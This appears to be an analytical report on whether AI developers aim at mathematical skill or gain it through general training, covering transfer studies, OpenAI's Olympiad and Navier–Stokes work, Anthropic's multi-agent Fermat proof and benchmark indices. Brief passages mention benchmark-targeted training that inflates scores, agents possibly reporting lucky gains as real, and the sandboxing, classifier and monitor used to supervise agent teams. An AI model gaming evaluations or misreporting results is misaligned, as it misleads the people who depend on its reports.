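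Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. It altered the use of connectives such as "but" and "so" the most. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. On tasks that need little reasoning, the internal representations of the long-solution copy shifted almost exactly as much as those of the reinforcement copy, but the long-solution copy scored far lower.

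The paper summarises transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the index was about 80%, but it falls to about 15% without the planning test, one of the four tests of other reasoning. The score on that test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and training by imitation raised it slightly more. Such a large jump from a low score suggests that the original model could already do much of the planning but didn't give its answers in the expected form.

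Two studies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show how much the format of answers can affect a score. Yuan and colleagues measured its GPQA score as 7% before training and 35% after training on mathematics alone. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured 43.4% both before and after. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model at 7% must be failing to give readable answers. Much of the gain that Yuan's team found probably came from the model learning to give readable answers, which any training with an answer format might have taught it.

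Yin's experiment is the most useful of these because it compares mathematics with an alternative. The researchers trained copies of the same model with the same algorithm, using 5,000 prompts for each. One copy got competition mathematics with checked answers. Another got ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its replies without ever seeing a correct answer. The table gives the results as percentages.

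| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's programming, but chat training improved it almost as much. Chat training also matched mathematics training on ordinary mathematics problems and fell behind only on competition problems. Formatting can't explain the gains on MATH500, since only 1.8% of the original model's answers there had sound reasoning but the wrong format. Both kinds of training seem to teach the model a general habit of working things out more carefully, and mathematics is one of several ways to teach it.

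Cheng's team found clearer limits. They trained models of two sizes on 3,000 examples from each of six subjects and tested every combination. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training on other subjects, but performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and reading tables improved mainly with training on the same kind of task. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house and owns which pet, a model that Cheng's team trained on all six subjects scored 39%. Two models of the same size that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1%.

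In a comparison of a mixed set of mathematics problems with a harder selection, the harder problems raised the AIME score by 5.9 points but lowered HumanEval by 9.2. Performance on HumanEval, the easier of two programming tests, collapsed partway through training, while performance on the harder test barely changed. This result is discouraging for a company hoping that difficult mathematics would make its models better at everything, though it comes from a single small model.

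### Programming, science and agents

Three NVIDIA papers from 2025 support the link between mathematics and programming. *AceReason-Nemotron* found that a model trained on programming scored substantially higher if it had trained on mathematics first. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* confirmed, using stronger starting models, that training on mathematics alone improved programming. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, where a model was trained in successive stages, the mathematics stage helped with programming problems of medium difficulty, while the programming stage gave the largest boost and accounted for the gains on hard problems.

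The evidence on science is more mixed. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that mathematics training raised Qwen3-4B's GPQA score by about 9 points and science training by about 27. In *WildSci* (2026), a smaller model trained only on mathematics improved at mathematics but not at science, whereas training on questions drawn from scientific papers improved both. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), training on questions about technical documents also improved both, raising GPQA by more than 8 points and mathematics scores by less. These studies give a developer that mainly wants a scientific assistant little reason to start with mathematics training.

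Training on mathematics produces small gains on agent tasks, which are closer to what an automated researcher would do. In the experiment by Yuan's team, training on mathematics alone raised success in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model types commands, from 1.3% to 11.6%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model earned more partial credit after training but still bought exactly the right item less than 1% of the time. Adding the puzzle games with move-by-move scores improved results in both.

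The skills a model practises may matter more than the subject. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models that solved mathematics problems using fixed reference material with models that had to look up what they needed. The models given fixed material did worse than the untrained model on a test of searching for information, while the gains of those that looked things up extended beyond mathematics. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training in Sokoban prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training in the more realistic ALFWorld. Agents generalised best from environments that required complex planning and gave them a lot of information to process. A typical mathematics problem requires planning, but it states everything relevant in a few lines.

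Training on office work can improve a model's programming, according to *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026). Mathematics had a head start as training material because its problems and answers already existed. That advantage shrinks as researchers build checkable versions of more kinds of useful work.

### From small models to the largest ones

These experiments are a poor guide to what more mathematical training would do for a leading model. Most began with a model that had never had this kind of training, so they measured the first and easiest gains. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and programming. OpenAI and Anthropic already train their models on many subjects, so they need to know what further training on hard mathematics would add. *Nemotron-Cascade* comes closest to testing this, since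 its model had already been through other stages of training. Mathematics brought a modest improvement in that model's programming.

Nearly all the studies also used Qwen models. Cheng's team cites work by others in which these models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, an effect that is much weaker in other model families. Qwen models had probably already been trained on so much mathematics that almost any further training brought out what they had learned. If so, some of the apparent transfer comes from abilities the models had before the further training.

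These studies could also underestimate transfer, because larger models may learn more from reinforcement learning. On AIME, Cheng's smaller model was more accurate than its untrained version on a single try, but the untrained version caught up when both had 64 tries at each problem. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, stayed ahead however many tries its untrained version had. That suggests it had gained some new ability, and a frontier model trained for far longer on far harder problems might gain much more. The studies therefore can't disprove Pachocki's claim that mathematical reasoning definitely transfers to AI research. But they do show that high scores in both subjects aren't enough to support it, since general training can raise both.

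### OpenAI's Olympiad project

The people who trained OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model described a different benefit. When an interviewer for Sequoia Capital asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Alex Wei instead said that the team had been developing general methods for improving reinforcement learning and was excited to apply them in other subjects. On this account, the methods carry over to other subjects even if the model's skill at geometry doesn't.

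The core team was Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. Wei's ideas for a new technique came together about six months before the interview, and the push for the Olympiad took the last couple of months. Some colleagues were sceptical, and Brown recalled one who would have accepted two-to-one odds against a gold medal. Early progress on tasks that are hard to verify persuaded the team to go on. Earlier reinforcement learning had relied on answers that a program could check.

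Proofs were useful to the researchers because they are hard to grade, but not impossible. The researchers used proofs in ordinary language, although the official AI track used Lean. Wei said that far more of the world is open to informal reasoning than anyone could formalise. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), he called mathematics "a very good proving ground" because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, which they can't do with a poem. Hsu added that a proof may be mostly right with some errors, or right but badly written, which makes it more like the things people want help with.

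The contest also tested how long a model could keep working. Wei put the time people need at seconds for a grade-school problem, around ten minutes for an AIME problem, an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem and perhaps 1,500 hours for a piece of research. The model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and three former medallists graded its proofs. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. It gave no answer to the sixth, which pleased the team because earlier models would have invented one.

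Bubeck and Ryu later made a broader version of the same argument, that a model learns from proofs to catch its own mistakes. Hsu said in 2025 that colleagues were already applying the team's methods outside mathematics, and that GPT-5 did not have them but future models would. Neither interview includes a measurement of how much the methods helped elsewhere. Still, the team had practical reasons to expect some benefit. They used the same infrastructure as the group behind OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, and Brown, who had spent years on programs that played only poker or the board game Diplomacy, said they had deliberately avoided building another system for a single task.

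Brown also pointed out that long tasks slow research, because testing a model that thinks for a month takes a month. Mathematical tasks have the same delay, but at least the developer knows at the end whether the work was correct.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a test of teamwork

Anthropic has used mathematics to test how well large groups of agents work together. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

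The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links every statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can see which ones are ready to prove. Each proof has its own file, so many agents can work without overwriting one another's work. The graph, which Columbia's DAPLab (2026) describes as a simple idea, enabled capable agents that had been unable to cooperate to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

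By November Anthropic was using the same theorem to test whether a newer model could manage without the platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. They had a shell, a file editor, the version-control system Git and a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. No researcher steered them, although the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which also encouraged it to keep going. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the September project and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

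The two runs are not a fair comparison, because the November agents started with 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved, a list of 60 target statements and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment". It was also fairly cheap. It used about two billion tokens, a third of the original six billion, which would cost a customer around $80,000 at the price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), not counting what the agents read.

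The exercise added little to mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same proof, thinks the September result shows only what formalisation can now do, and nothing about mathematics. For a developer interested in automated research, the existing proof makes the exercise a better test, since any failure would come from the agents' execution or coordination and not from a missing proof. Anthropic also practised supervising the agents. Each worked in a sealed environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

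But a formal proof is about the easiest large project to divide among agents. The proof checker Lean verifies each finished piece, so no agent can pass a false lemma to the others. In AI research, one agent might report that a new training rule works when the gain was luck, and hundreds of others could build on it for days. Software falls somewhere between the two. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines for $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. Anthropic could therefore practise coordinating agents without any mathematics, on work closer to what its own engineers do.

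### Whose purpose does a training ground serve?

A company would want its models to reason better whether it planned to sell them, use them for drug discovery or automate its own laboratory. Hsu described the Olympiad work as serving both artificial general intelligence and "better models that users can actually use". Anthropic published its account of the 1,000 agents on a site for developers who use Claude, on the day it released the new model. Customers who want to run large teams of agents were an obvious audience for it. The release announcement listed the Fermat proof next to software migrations and black-hole physics. Evidence that mathematics improves general reasoning therefore makes the internal-use explanation less necessary, because companies with other goals would have the same reason to invest.

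The Olympiad project did help OpenAI's AI research directly, though in an unexpected way. Wei's team used mathematical proofs to learn how to train models on tasks that are hard to score. That made the work worthwhile whether or not anyone used the finished model to design a training run. This fits Pachocki's account of mathematics as a guide that OpenAI later outgrew, but it doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes proof.

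A company that wanted an automated researcher might train on mathematics even if AI research were its only goal, because reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts. If each of the 8,192 attempts in one of Cheng's training steps required an hour-long experiment on a single chip, that step would use almost a year of the chip's time, whereas checking 8,192 numerical answers takes very little computation. Mathematics could therefore be a faster substitute for practice at research. Whether it is a good substitute depends on how much extra mathematics improves a strong model's choice of experiments, which none of these studies measured. A developer could find out by giving one copy of a model more mathematics and another copy more programming, then setting both to work on its own research problems, though it would have little reason to publish the answer.

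## Do labs aim at mathematical strength, or does it come with general ability?

Mathematical strength seems to come largely with general training, especially training on tasks that a program can score. But the leading developers' models differ in ways that general ability alone doesn't explain, and nobody outside the companies knows how much mathematics goes into their training.

### What each explanation predicts

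A developer that chose its models' abilities to help its own AI research would put coding and running experiments first, because its researchers mostly use agents for those. It would turn to mathematics later, perhaps once derivations became a bottleneck. Developers with the same research goal should also end up with similar models. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to automate AI research, and building a language model involves much the same work at either company. If one company's models were consistently better at mathematics and the other's at software, the shared goal could not explain the difference.

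These predictions are loose. Two companies can share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, and Pachocki believes that mathematical reasoning transfers to AI research. A company that wanted to sell coding tools, as Anthropic does, would also build a strong coding model, so putting coding first isn't evidence of internal use over sales. A model that was better at mathematics than at coding would be more informative, because it would count against the idea that the developer had chosen its strengths for research.

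If mathematical strength is a by-product of general ability, it should improve with each stronger model, even when the developer was concentrating on something else, and it should stay close to the model's general level. Test scores are almost no help in detecting a publicity motive, because a company that wanted fame could pay to run whatever model it had on famous problems. The company's spending would be better evidence of that motive.

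### How Epoch AI scores mathematics separately

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a large collection of results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

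For the mathematics version, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates C from the mathematics results alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a mathematics score of 170 therefore did as well on those benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. The software engineering version works the same way.

A gap of three points is modest but visible. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.21, which is Epoch AI's slope for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. A model at 164 should then score 70% and a model at 167 should score 81%. With a slope of 0.08, the figure for WeirdML, they would score 58% and 64%. Epoch AI estimates that the best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so three points is about eleven weeks of progress.

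Epoch AI scales both versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than programming over several years. That comparison would have been an obvious test of the by-product explanation. Both versions can still show a sudden jump, or a company's models moving from below their general level to above it.

A more important limit is that the domain scores can't detect a priority that all developers share, because Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it. If every developer doubled its mathematical training, scores on mathematics benchmarks would rise everywhere, the benchmarks' estimated difficulty would fall, and no company's models would stand out. The scores can still help to explain why developers differ.

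Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which makes a model look better at a subject than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. It runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, partly to avoid relying on the scores developers choose to publish.

### Claude's strengths and Astra's

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compared Anthropic's models' results in software engineering and mathematics with their general scores. The advantage in software engineering appeared in most generations of Claude, including the latest. The weakness in mathematics had almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which were both within one point of their general level.

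OpenAI's model had the opposite profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 in September, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, four points above its general score, and 164 in software engineering, two points below it. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, three points above its own general score.

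If OpenAI had chosen Astra's strengths for AI research, the two numbers would probably be reversed. Anthropic's profile fits the internal-use explanation better than OpenAI's does, but the company's business would explain it just as well.

The September figures are too uncertain to be strong evidence on their own. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the general score of Claude Opus 5, released in July, runs from 158.9 to 164.7. Domain scores are probably less certain, since they can rest on as few as two benchmarks, so chance could explain a three-point difference between Astra and Fable 5.1. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern across generations of Claude, but that pattern could still arise if the programming benchmarks that Epoch AI uses happened to suit Claude's way of working.

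Other rankings of the two models disagree, and Anthropic's lead in programming was small enough to depend on who measured it and how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", and its table shows Astra beating Fable 5.1 on all five coding tests that have scores for both. But OpenAI picked the tests, and one of them was its own. On FrontierCode, which accounts for two of the five, OpenAI also gave Astra a message asking for tidy code that followed the project's conventions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, also found Astra ahead on one of the five, Terminal-Bench 4.0. On the same company's overall coding index, OpenAI's table gives Astra 67.0 and has no score for Fable 5.1, but two older Claude models scored slightly higher than Astra, Fable 5 with 67.2 and Opus 5 with 68.2.

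The difference seems to have persisted in the models of November 2026. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the two models led Epoch AI's general index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when she tried them on the group's own work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested the same models for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but the SemiAnalysis team described Astra as bad at software engineering. The best Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%. GDPx has only 206 tasks, so luck could explain Astra's overall lead.

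GDPx covers eleven fields in which its designers expect the strongest models to be most valuable. These include chip design, alignment and recursive self-improvement, but not mathematics. Evidently some informed outsiders think AI research is worth testing directly and don't see mathematics as a necessary stand-in for it.

Kan and colleagues also find OpenAI's recent models unpleasant to work with, which they attribute to very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples for the model to imitate. This is a guess, because OpenAI keeps its training process secret. If they are right, the same approach would favour subjects that can be scored automatically, including mathematics, even if nobody at OpenAI had singled it out. A company that relied more on examples of good professional programming might get a model like Claude.

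Anthropic's customers and OpenAI's history may be enough to explain the two profiles. Anthropic sells a popular coding agent and learns from how programmers use it. OpenAI used mathematics as a guide when developing its reasoning models. The profiles could differ in this way even if the companies agree about what an automated researcher needs.

### Mathematics gave way, and the scores still rose

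In September 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had moved mathematics below self-improvement and alignment in its priorities, under the headline "GPT-6 Astra gives mathematicians a breather, and OpenAI says that's by design". Pachocki ranked them the same way in an essay that month.

OpenAI's launch announcement is consistent with this. It gives the most space to computer use, professional work, coding and security, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but no equivalent training for mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, adds that Pachocki regarded Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. The newsletter's staff had early access and ran more than 20 billion tokens through the model. They found that it could choose and train other models, label data, read logs and repair whole systems, which are the practical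 skills an AI laboratory would want first.

Astra was also much better at mathematics than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier. OpenAI's announcement gives percentages for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems, including Tier 4, its hardest set. It also gives results on other kinds of work.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
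|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 37.3 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 | 21.4 | 52.6 |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 41.4 | 17.4 | 31.4 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 | – | – |

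Sol failed 17% of the Tier 4 problems and Astra failed 2.4%. If OpenAI was concentrating on other things, this is the best evidence that mathematics can improve without being a target. The Claude scores also support the by-product explanation. Fable 5, from the developer with the supposed weakness in mathematics, did better on Tier 4 than Sol, which OpenAI released a month later. The lead is only a couple of problems, since most of the Tier 4 percentages would fit a set of 41. If the set has 41 problems, Astra missed one and Fable 5.1 missed five.

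However, the table doesn't support the idea that general ability raises every score together. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was far better than Fable 5 at scientific work on a command line but no better on Tier 4. OpenAI's models improved a great deal at mathematics between Sol and Astra, but hardly at all on LifeSciBench, where they had plenty of room to improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many subjects, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

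A narrower version of the by-product explanation fits these results better. Training on tasks with checkable outcomes makes a model better at subjects that resemble those tasks, and mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check. Work in the life sciences often lacks a quick and certain check, which might be why heavy training on other tasks improved it so little. But this version makes the distinction between a target and a by-product less clear, because the checkable tasks in general training probably include many mathematics problems. A developer might use them because they are easy to score, with no particular interest in the answers.

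That would also reconcile OpenAI's stated priorities with Astra's score. Pachocki wrote about mathematics research, where a model may have to spend days finding its own approach to a problem. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check. OpenAI could put little effort into mathematics research and still train Astra on thousands of problems like those in FrontierMath. The company has not published what it trained Astra on.

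Tier 4 has also become too easy to show what OpenAI gave up. Astra's score could have risen by only another 2.4 points, even if the company had trained it much harder on mathematics. By the formula above, a benchmark gives little information about models that score near 100%. On 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, Epoch AI announced a replacement for such tests, FrontierMath Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026, within a fixed budget.

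Even at Astra's launch, OpenAI published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. The best previous proof had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that to 186. It also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps that had not changed in more than 80 years.

### The next model surprised OpenAI's mathematicians

OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August, before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, this model solved the Navier–Stokes problem and then more than 100 other long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI wrote that the pace "has surprised the mathematicians within OpenAI".

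The surprise of the company's own mathematicians is consistent with what the by-product explanation would predict. If the company had set out to build the world's best mathematician, they should have seen the progress coming. Their reaction suggests that nobody had planned for progress on this scale.

There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. People can aim at something and still be surprised by how well they succeed. The mathematicians at OpenAI may not have chosen the training tasks, or even known what they were. And by 21 September, the company was facing a lot of anger over Navier–Stokes and announcing a group of outside advisers to help it deal with the profession. Saying that the results surprised everyone makes OpenAI look better than saying that it planned to overwhelm a field without warning.

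OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes effort four days after training began and had a solution four days later, on 5 September. Training a leading model from scratch takes far longer than eight days, so OpenAI was probably training an existing model further, most likely with reinforcement learning. Whatever this stage contained, it seems to have produced what OpenAI called a "step change in performance".

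The gain in mathematics was a remarkable by-product if the training tasks were mainly programming, experiments and office work. But if they were mainly proofs, OpenAI was aiming at mathematics while its chief scientist, Pachocki, said it would need "additional focus". He published those words on 6 September, the day after the agents found their solution, though he may have written them earlier or with Astra in mind. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing roughly what share of the new training was mathematical, which would help competitors only a little.

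Anthropic's experience suggests that mathematical strength comes with general ability. Axios reported on 8 September that its unreleased Claude model had made its advance related to the Riemann hypothesis. Two companies whose released models had different strengths had therefore produced results related to famous problems within weeks of each other. Their training may have become more similar in private, but a simpler explanation is that any sufficiently strong reasoning model can do this kind of mathematics if someone pays to run it for long enough.

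### What the demonstrations cost

The tokens that a model produces give a rough idea of the cost of running it. OpenAI reported that its agents produced about 300 billion output tokens on the Millennium Prize problems and a few others, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The internal model had no public price. Astra cost customers $50 per million output tokens, so the arithmetic at that price is

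300,000 million-token units × $50 = $15 million

| Effort | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | OpenAI's token estimate at Sol's prices | $2,000 |
| Navier–Stokes alone, September | 130 billion output tokens at Astra's price | $6.5 million |
| All problems in the September effort | 300 billion output tokens at Astra's price | $15 million |
| 372 results, October | $100 to $1,000 each, as Leech and colleagues estimated | $37,000 to $372,000 |

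Willison understood OpenAI's $2,000 figure to be the limit for each of the August results. If so, the ten results cost up to $20,000 in total, which doesn't change the comparison. The October row excludes failed attempts, and including them could bring its total to as much as $4 million.

The $15 million figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit, so the company would have paid less to run Astra itself, but the internal model may have been larger and more expensive to run. The figure also excludes staff, the cost of training the model, and the text the agents read. If they read ten tokens for each one they wrote, the input would have added $30 million at Astra's full price of $10 per million tokens, although discounts for text a model has read before would have reduced this considerably.

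These sums are small compared with what OpenAI spends on research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At that rate, $15 million would have covered about 26 hours. Even if the input tokens tripled the cost of the September effort, and the October results cost the full $4 million, the total would be just under 1% of the 2024 figure. OpenAI's research budget has almost certainly grown since then.

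The mathematical sciences division of the US National Science Foundation had roughly $240 million a year in the early 2020s, so OpenAI's September effort would have used up about three weeks of its budget. A university department could not have paid for it. OpenAI could have done so without thinking mathematics was important, as long as it thought a few days of favourable attention, or the satisfaction of matching a rival, was worth the money.

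OpenAI's spending on the Millennium problems is best compared with its researchers' daily use of agents, since the company values both at public prices. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, according to The Rundown AI. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use $15 million worth, the amount spent on the Millennium problems, in a little over six working days. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its research staff, and the heaviest users far exceed the median, but even a few hundred researchers would use that much on coding, experiments and repairs within a month. This is what one would expect if OpenAI put internal research first and worked on famous proofs only occasionally.

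None of this shows how much developers spend on making models good at mathematics, and no developer publishes that figure. The money would go on problems, expert graders and, above all, computing for reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had devoted 5% of its estimated 2024 spending on research computing to mathematical training, it would have spent $250 million, more than sixteen times the estimate for the Millennium effort, and outsiders would have had no way to tell.

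## How does what labs show in public differ from what they have and use?

AI developers' published results make their models' everyday work look more mathematical, and more reliably successful, than it is. They also tend to understate what the best internal models can do, because developers use those models for weeks or months before release and keep some of the findings secret.

### Theorems in public, code at work

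OpenAI described its models' work in two posts in September 2026. The first, on the 6th, gave figures on how its researchers use agents, mostly for coding and for keeping experiments running. The second, on the 8th, announced the Navier–Stokes proof. Someone who read only the second post would have had a poor idea of what an OpenAI model does on a normal working day.

Even the proof depended on routine agent work. OpenAI's staff used the coding agent Codex to sort through the findings of thousands of other agents, and GPT-6 Astra to translate the finished argument into Lean. Both jobs resemble the help that AI researchers get from agents every day, and neither would have made the news on its own.

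Theorems would dominate the public record even if a company spent hardly any time on them, because outsiders can check a proof but learn almost nothing from it about how the company trains its models. Outsiders could rarely test a claim about a faster training program without the company's own code and hardware, and competitors could copy the method if the company explained it. Debugging usually leaves nothing to publish. People who follow the announcements will therefore overestimate how much staff use their models for mathematics, and may underestimate how much the models help with everything else.

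The announcements can also make the models seem more independent than they are. In its post on research use, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't show the public a model setting priorities or making those judgments.

### The First Proof comparison

*First Proof*, a set of ten research problems from February 2026, is the best direct comparison between public and internal models. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took the problems from their own unpublished work. They already had proofs of about five pages or less, which they encrypted and posted online, and they gave everyone about a week to try the problems before revealing the answers. They meant to use only problems whose answers had never appeared online, but there were at least two partial exceptions. A rough sketch for the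 first problem was on its author's homepage, and the tenth problem's author later found the main idea of the best AI solution in an existing paper.

On 4 and 5 February the organisers tried the problems on the best public models they could get, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one of which told the model to work out the answer without searching the web. Counting the best answer to each problem, the public models got only the ninth and tenth essentially right. OpenAI's internal model, which was still in training, probably solved five, including those two.

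| Problem | Best public attempt in the organisers' trials | OpenAI's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A series of steps that made no sense to the problem's author | Probably correct |
| 5 | The right statement, but a sketchy or garbled proof | Probably correct |
| 6 | No proof: GPT-5.2 Pro gave up and Gemini's argument became vague | Probably correct |
| 9 | Essentially correct | Probably correct |
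| 10 | Correct, and more efficient than the author's own solution | Probably correct |

OpenAI itself judged the internal model's answers, after experts had commented. The public models often failed the other problems by sidestepping the question. The third problem asked for a random process with a particular long-run behaviour and ruled out building the required formula into the process. The models built it in anyway, using a standard recipe that works for any formula. On the second problem, they sometimes proved an easier statement, and the answers didn't always make this clear.

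According to James R. Lee, the internal model could solve only problems 9 and 10 when he first tried it, the same two as the public models. As training continued, it solved problem 6, and two days later problem 4. It seems to have started roughly level with the public models and moved ahead within days, which suggests that the extra training accounts for a good part of the gap.

The two tests were also run under different conditions, which may explain part of the difference. The organisers didn't discuss the problems with the models or prompt them to improve their answers. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts.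 Scientific American reported at the time that the rules disallowed human mathematical input, though the organisers had no way to enforce them.

During the test week, amateurs and professional mathematicians linked several public models together so that the models could check each other for mistakes. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, these groups solved only one more problem, for a total of three. Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent appeared to solve six, although experts disagreed about one of them, and Google said that there had been "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI and Google together solved as many as eight. The magazine called the gap unexplained and suggested three possible causes: better unreleased models, better ways of combining models, or undisclosed human help. Google's claim and the public groups'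 poor results both make human help the least likely main cause.

So anyone who judged AI in February 2026 by trying the problems on ChatGPT would have seriously underestimated the best internal models. But they would have overestimated what OpenAI's model could do alone if they had judged it by the company's five proofs.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, for which the organisers tightened the rules. They ran every test themselves and accepted only systems that used publicly available models. The systems got ten new problems, 24 hours and no further instructions. Thirty expert referees marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that made repeated calls to public models. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four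 systems gave an answer that passed, although several other public models had failed on all ten when the organisers were choosing the problems.

The problems were new and the score combines four systems, so it isn't strictly comparable with OpenAI's five. Still, by the beginning of June the public seems to have had access to systems roughly as good as OpenAI's February model. The stricter rules made the second test much fairer, but they also prevented it from showing what the companies had internally by then. Abouzaid told Scientific American that the team would have to run any model that wasn't public, "because otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing".

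### How much computing a result takes

A model's apparent ability also depends on how much computing its owner is willing to use on one problem. The Navier–Stokes run is an extreme case. OpenAI had been training the model it used since 28 August 2026. On Tuesday 1 September, after the rumours about Anthropic, the company launched agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others.

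The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem can be settled by proving either that the flow always stays smooth or that it can break down. OpenAI gave the different versions of the problem to different groups, so it didn't have to guess which outcome was true.

The breakthrough came from an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Mathematicians often study them alongside the Navier–Stokes equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even when no outside force acts on it. OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected this, and decided that Navier–Stokes was now their best chance. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those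 agents the Euler proof to start from.

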